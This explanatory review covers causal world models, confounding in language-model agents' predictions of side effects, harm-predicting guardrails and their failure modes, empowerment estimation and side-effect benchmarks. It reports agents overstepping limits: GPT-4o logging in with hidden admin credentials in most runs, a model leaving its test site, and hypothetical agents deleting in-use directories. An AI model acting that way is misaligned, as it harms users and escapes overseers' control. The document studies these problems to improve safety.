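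### Must a capable agent learn a causal model anyway?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned an approximate causal model, however its designers trained it. The agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision. An experimenter changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent does well after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions almost always reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.

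The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a valley will flood. The experimenter causes a storm with probability p, and otherwise prevents any flood. The agent knows p but not which of these happened, so it should predict a flood when p × P(flood | do(storm)) exceeds 0.5. If it switches at p = 5/6, the probability of a flood after a forced storm must be 0.6. The experimenter can recover the rest of the model by using other mixtures of interventions. If the agent performs slightly worse than optimally, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links.

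Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, as when a program classifies images, so it excludes the cases in which an agent could have side effects. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that do change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. But the model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. If a vase makes no difference to moving a box, a robot that is rewarded only for moving the box need not learn what breaks the vase. A penalty for breaking the vase would make it affect the robot's utility, but designers would first need a penalty that measures the right thing.

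Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can try to make the transition happen at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals gives an estimate P̂. For an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent,

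|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned about rare accidents. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned a model.

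In tests of a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences of subgoals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A vase that stays broken violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible side effects.

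*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and do well on average rather than on every goal. The recovered model is causal only to the extent that choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. Unless the environment is deterministic, even a perfect model of this kind doesn't generally determine what would have happened in the same case under another action. Case-by-case impact measures and path-specific objectives need that information. When part of the state is hidden, a competent agent must remember what distinguishes situations with different prospects, such as a loose shelf and a sound one, but its behaviour need not reveal the underlying probabilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that the earlier theorems assume the agent is given the identity of its task or environment. Without it, the agent's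 knowledge of the world has to be in its memory.

A model that predicts the next state may also leave out causal links within a state. It might correctly predict that a door will be open and an alarm will be ringing without showing whether the door set off the alarm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

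None of these theorems shows that a side-effect penalty will use the agent's model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent plans with it. A competent agent could still receive its penalty from a separate value network trained on a confounded log. Richens and colleagues hope that designers will extract world models from capable agents and use them for safety. A designer could then simulate the no-op, as accurately as the model allows. But as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. An agent that learned only from the draught-sensing controller's log couldn't work out what stepping away does in a draught, however long it trained.

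## Do language-model agents condition or intervene when they predict side effects?

A language model starts out much like an agent that has learned only from someone else's log. It is first trained to predict the next word of existing text, so it learns how likely each continuation is given the words before it. Much of that text records what people did, but often leaves out their reasons. An agent built on the model must predict the effects of its own actions, which it chose for different reasons. By default, it conditions on those actions as if a person in the training data had taken them.

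### Two boxes and a demonstrator who knows

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. A demonstrator always knows which box holds the prize and opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. Every opened box in the recordings contains the prize.

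As a prediction about the demonstrator, "the opened box contains the prize" is correct. But suppose the model now has to open a box itself. It can only guess, and it opens box 1. With θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box opened, the two ways of predicting the result are

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

In the first line, opening box 1 counts as evidence that the prize is there, so the model becomes certain of it. Ortega and colleagues call this false certainty a self-delusion. In the second line, the odds stay even. Both methods would give the same answer if the model could see θ before choosing. The model's guess has no connection with θ, so an evidential agent that knew how it had made its choice would also leave the odds unchanged. The error therefore doesn't come from evidential decision theory.

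The same thing can happen with side effects. Suppose a directory on a company's server is equally likely to be abandoned or in use. The engineers in the training data always know which, and delete only abandoned ones. In their records, nobody loses work whether an engineer deletes a directory or leaves it alone. A model that conditions therefore predicts no loss either way, and the penalty for deleting is zero. If the agent deletes directories without knowing which are in use, it destroys somebody's work half the time, so the penalty should be 0.5.

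The agent could avoid the error by checking whether anyone uses the directory. But once it has written that it will delete the directory, it also treats that sentence as evidence that the directory is abandoned, so a check seems unnecessary.

Over a long task the error can grow. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A demonstrator who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the demonstrator without being told which arm is best. If the model conditions on its own pulls, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best by six, and winning nothing then divides them by three. The odds therefore double after a losing pull. If the model treats its pulls as interventions, it updates only on the payout, and a losing pull cuts the odds to a third.

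In two of three 20-pull runs, the conditioning model ended up mostly repeating a wrong arm. The intervening model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three. These were simulations with known probabilities, not tests of a trained language model, but Ortega and colleagues argue that conversations have the same structure, with the user's words as observations, the model's words as actions, and the user's intention hidden. Conditioning and intervening give nearly the same prediction when the conversation makes the intention clear, but they can differ a great deal when the intention is ambiguous. Generated text that ends up in later training data can also reinforce a model's errors.

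### Training on one's own actions

A model can't correct this from the recordings alone, because the right answer depends on the causal structure. The recordings would look the same if opening a box made the prize appear in it, and in that case certainty would be justified.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken, and training makes that action more probable. But the model's own action stays in the history, and the environment responds to it. The model learns to predict observations by training on these actual responses. In the box game, it would open the wrong box half the time and find a frog, so it would learn that its own choice of box is not evidence of where the prize is.

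This requires an expert who is available while the model acts. Recordings alone aren't enough because, when the model's action differs from the recorded one, they don't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to another recording that starts with the model's action, but its hidden task might be different. Collecting more recordings doesn't help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning to adapt from recordings alone as an open problem, and thought it would require assumptions about the hidden factors.

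Reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts should supply part of what is missing, because the agent's actions no longer depend on what a demonstrator knew. An agent that lost reward whenever it deleted a directory in use would probably learn to check first. But this corrects only mistakes that lower the reward. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent isn't penalized when a colleague loses a file. An agent can also learn to choose better actions without getting better at predicting what would happen if it did nothing, and an impact measure needs that prediction.

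### What follows "the agent did nothing"?

Records of inaction are an unusual sample. An agent may do nothing because there was no work, because it crashed, or because it refused a dangerous request. Suppose an agent maintains a database for 1,000 nights, as follows:

| Kind of night | Number | Is the agent idle? | Chance of data loss if it is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 700 | never | 0.10 |
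| Quiet | 280 | always | 0 |
| Network fault | 20 | always | 0.50 |

If someone switched the agent off every night, there would be 80 losses in 1,000 nights, a rate of 0.08. In the log, the agent is idle on 300 nights and a loss occurs on 10 of them, so conditioning gives 0.033. Suppose the engineers write a report only after a network fault. The words "the agent did nothing" then appear only in accounts of the 20 nights with a fault, and a model trained on the reports would predict a loss with probability 0.5. As in the vaccine storeroom, a baseline that high would make a harmful plan look acceptable.

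Telling the model that tonight is busy isn't enough, because the agent was never idle on a busy night, so the log has no overlap there. A language model will still give a fluent answer based on similar text it has processed, and the answer may not show that no actual case supports it.

Language models have an advantage over an agent that learns only from a log of states and actions, because text also includes explanations of causes. A manual may describe what happens when a backup doesn't run, and a research report may describe an experiment. A designer could ask the model what would happen if an engineer switched the agent off on a randomly chosen busy night. The model would still be conditioning, but on a description of an intervention, and its answer might be close to the interventional one.

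The designer can't assume that the model will distinguish between observing an event and causing it while it is working. Ortega and colleagues say that an observed event and the same event set by intervention are best treated as different symbols, which the model has to learn separately. Three events with two possible outcomes each have 8 possible histories, but 64 if the history also records whether each event was observed or set. A model might explain confounding correctly when asked and still treat its own last command as evidence that the command was safe. One could test its predictions about inaction by copying a sandbox, asking the model what will happen in the copy if the agent stays idle, and then running the copy with the agent idle.

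### Predicting harm before an action

Some researchers want a separate predictor to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking any action whose probability of harm is too high. For an agent in state s that is considering action a, they suggest

P(harm | s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) P(harm | s′)

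where s′ is the next state (leaving out the reward). The predictor doesn't know which theory of the world is true, so it looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed the one this cautious theory gives.

The formula is conditional. In the paper's illustration, a theory also describes the policy that produced the data. A footnote limits the transition probabilities to state-action pairs with non-zero probability, which is a form of overlap. If s contains everything that affects both the action and the outcome, the formula also gives the interventional answer. But in the directory example, the conditional probability of loss after a deletion is zero, so a predictor that reported zero would satisfy a bound on that probability while the agent destroyed work half the time.

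A cautious version of the method, which allows several theories to fit the data equally well, may avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues apply it to two theories that agree until a recording device fails. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the device records harm. If the set of candidate theories is large enough, it retains both, and the guardrail uses the one that gives the higher probability of harm. The same approach could retain two explanations of the engineers' log, one in which deletion is safe and one in which the engineers knew what to delete. Each theory would have to supply an interventional probability of harm, which the framework allows.

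However, the guardrail may block too much. It was tested in a simulated game with ten actions, in which too high a reward sets off an explosion. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail that used many theories rejected almost every action, while one that used very few often allowed actions that caused explosions. The simulator carried out the permitted actions, so these outcomes were observed, not just predicted. The guardrail compares harm with a fixed limit, not with what would happen if the agent did nothing, so if harm is likely whatever the agent does, the guardrail may reject even the action that would reduce the harm most.

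*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) does compare acting with inaction. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level if the system abstained. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose harm has probability 0.10 if the system releases an answer and 0.01 if someone makes it abstain. Releasing the answer then multiplies the odds of harm by 11.

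Now suppose the system has mostly abstained on dangerous requests, and 20% of those users caused harm anyway. The odds of harm are 0.25 after an abstention and only 0.11 after the system releases the answer. If the predictor conditions on abstaining, releasing the answer appears to cut the odds of harm by more than half.

The design can avoid this mistake. Citing earlier work by Ortega and others, the researchers treat each released prediction as an intervention and require the predictor to answer questions of the form Q(y | x, do(output = q)), where abstaining is one possible output. Setting the output may change the probability of later events but not of earlier ones. The model with the two boxes broke this rule. The researchers suggest training the predictor on statements in do-notation, generated from small causal models, and on toy cases where a prediction influences its own outcome.

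This requirement covers the predictor's own outputs, but the actions that need checking may come from another system. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. If the query only conditions on someone deploying the patch, the patch may look safe because engineers usually test patches before deploying them. Whoever writes the query has to put the deployment inside the do-operator as well.

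Another part of the design deals with reports being a selected sample. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor learns to estimate whether a statement is true, whereas a language model first learns which words come next. Contested claims enter the predictor's data as facts about who said what. For example, "The agent did nothing" might become "an engineer wrote in an incident report that the agent did nothing". The predictor could then account for engineers writing reports mostly after faults, but it would still have to infer why the agent was idle.

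The 2026 proposal contains requirements, arguments and proofs but no experiments. Its safety guarantee is relative to the beliefs that the data and the prior support, so if several causal models fit the data, the answer depends partly on the prior. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training questions about how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to them.

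### Estimating an agent's empowerment from its transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much each action reveals about a later state, beyond what the current state already reveals. They average

log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)]

over an agent's own behaviour, choosing at random how far ahead to look. Unlike channel capacity, this "effective empowerment" doesn't search for the most informative mix of actions, so it reflects the influence an agent usually exerts, not what it could exert. A neural network learns to estimate it from transcripts of completed runs.

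The agents actually carried out these runs, but the estimate of what another action would have led to comes from other runs. That estimate can be confounded because the estimator doesn't see the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals. It first types the goal's name into a box that does nothing, then opens the matching page. The typed word would score 1 bit without influencing anything, like the disconnected lamp button. In this example, also conditioning on the goal would remove the error.

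In two simple games, Song and colleagues compared their network's estimates with directly calculated values and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. But the direct calculation also counts what followed each action in the recorded runs, so the agreement doesn't rule out confounding.

They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on web-browsing tasks. Across 16 combinations of model and website type, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task reward. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher empowerment score than its task performance on a copy of Reddit would suggest, because it left the test site for outside websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands and received varied error messages, which the measure counted as influence.

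The measure did pick out one important action. The researchers hid an administrator's login details on a website, and GPT-4o found them and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 (the researchers attribute negative scores to the approximation). A causal explanation is plausible because logging in gives the agent access to much more of the site. Forcing valid and invalid logins from the same page would confirm it.

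### Training an assistant to leave people their choices

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They take a point in an existing program and use a language model to find the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that continuation. The justification is that

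I(next word; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next word | text so far)

If the next word is almost certain, it can't carry much information about the later text, so by this measure the programmer gives up little influence when the assistant writes it.

However, this inequality concerns what people usually do rather than what they could do. It would therefore miss that the woman who heats her flat only on cold days has control, because the weather predicts her choices. The coding assistant is less worrying because the programmer can reject its suggestions.

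The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the training data, solutions to 4,138 programming problems. It also played the programmer in a test on 554 other problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the new training had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative.

In a double-blind study, 18 people tried the trained assistant and an untrained one in random order, and 78% preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). The study observed people using both assistants, but it measured how they liked and used them, not how much control they had over the result.

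### Finding changes that nobody asked for

Tests of computer-using agents usually let the agent act in a sandbox and then check for unwanted changes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists typical ones, such as deleting files, altering network settings, buying things and sending messages. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives agents harmless-sounding instructions inside a virtual machine, with the starting state and scoring rules set in advance. If nothing else changes the virtual machine, it would have stayed in its starting state without the agent, so comparing its state before and after the run gives the agent's effect. This doesn't require a separate run in which the agent does nothing.

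When other programs are running, evaluators can't assume that the agent caused every change. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether an agent completed its task by interfering with useful work on the same machine. If another job stops, it might have stopped without the agent. Evaluators can check whether the agent stopped it by running the same jobs with the agent idle, or sometimes by finding the agent's command to stop the job in the log.

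*SEAM* (2026) runs matched comparisons. Its tasks involve everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that the agent can notice only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. Each task has a harmless twin and a version that states the hazard explicitly. The explicit version moves one sentence and leaves the computer environment unchanged. This is an intervention, because the researchers set the wording themselves and read the outcomes from logs. However, it measures how the wording affects the agent's behaviour, not how the agent affects the world compared with doing nothing.

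In other tests, someone has to judge what the agent changed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that evaluators often can't anticipate side effects, such as unrequested items in a shopping cart, and recommends a separate check of the whole run to find them. If a language model does the checking, it may have to predict whether an item would have been in the cart if the agent had done nothing, and it can make the same mistakes in that prediction as the agent.

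This question doesn't arise in the benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, because it counts an unauthorised comment on a ticket as a violation whether or not a colleague would have written the same thing. This is a sensible test of whether an agent stays within its permissions, but it doesn't measure the comment's effects. To measure those, evaluators would have to run the same office twice, with people or simulated people who can respond, and leave the agent idle in one run.
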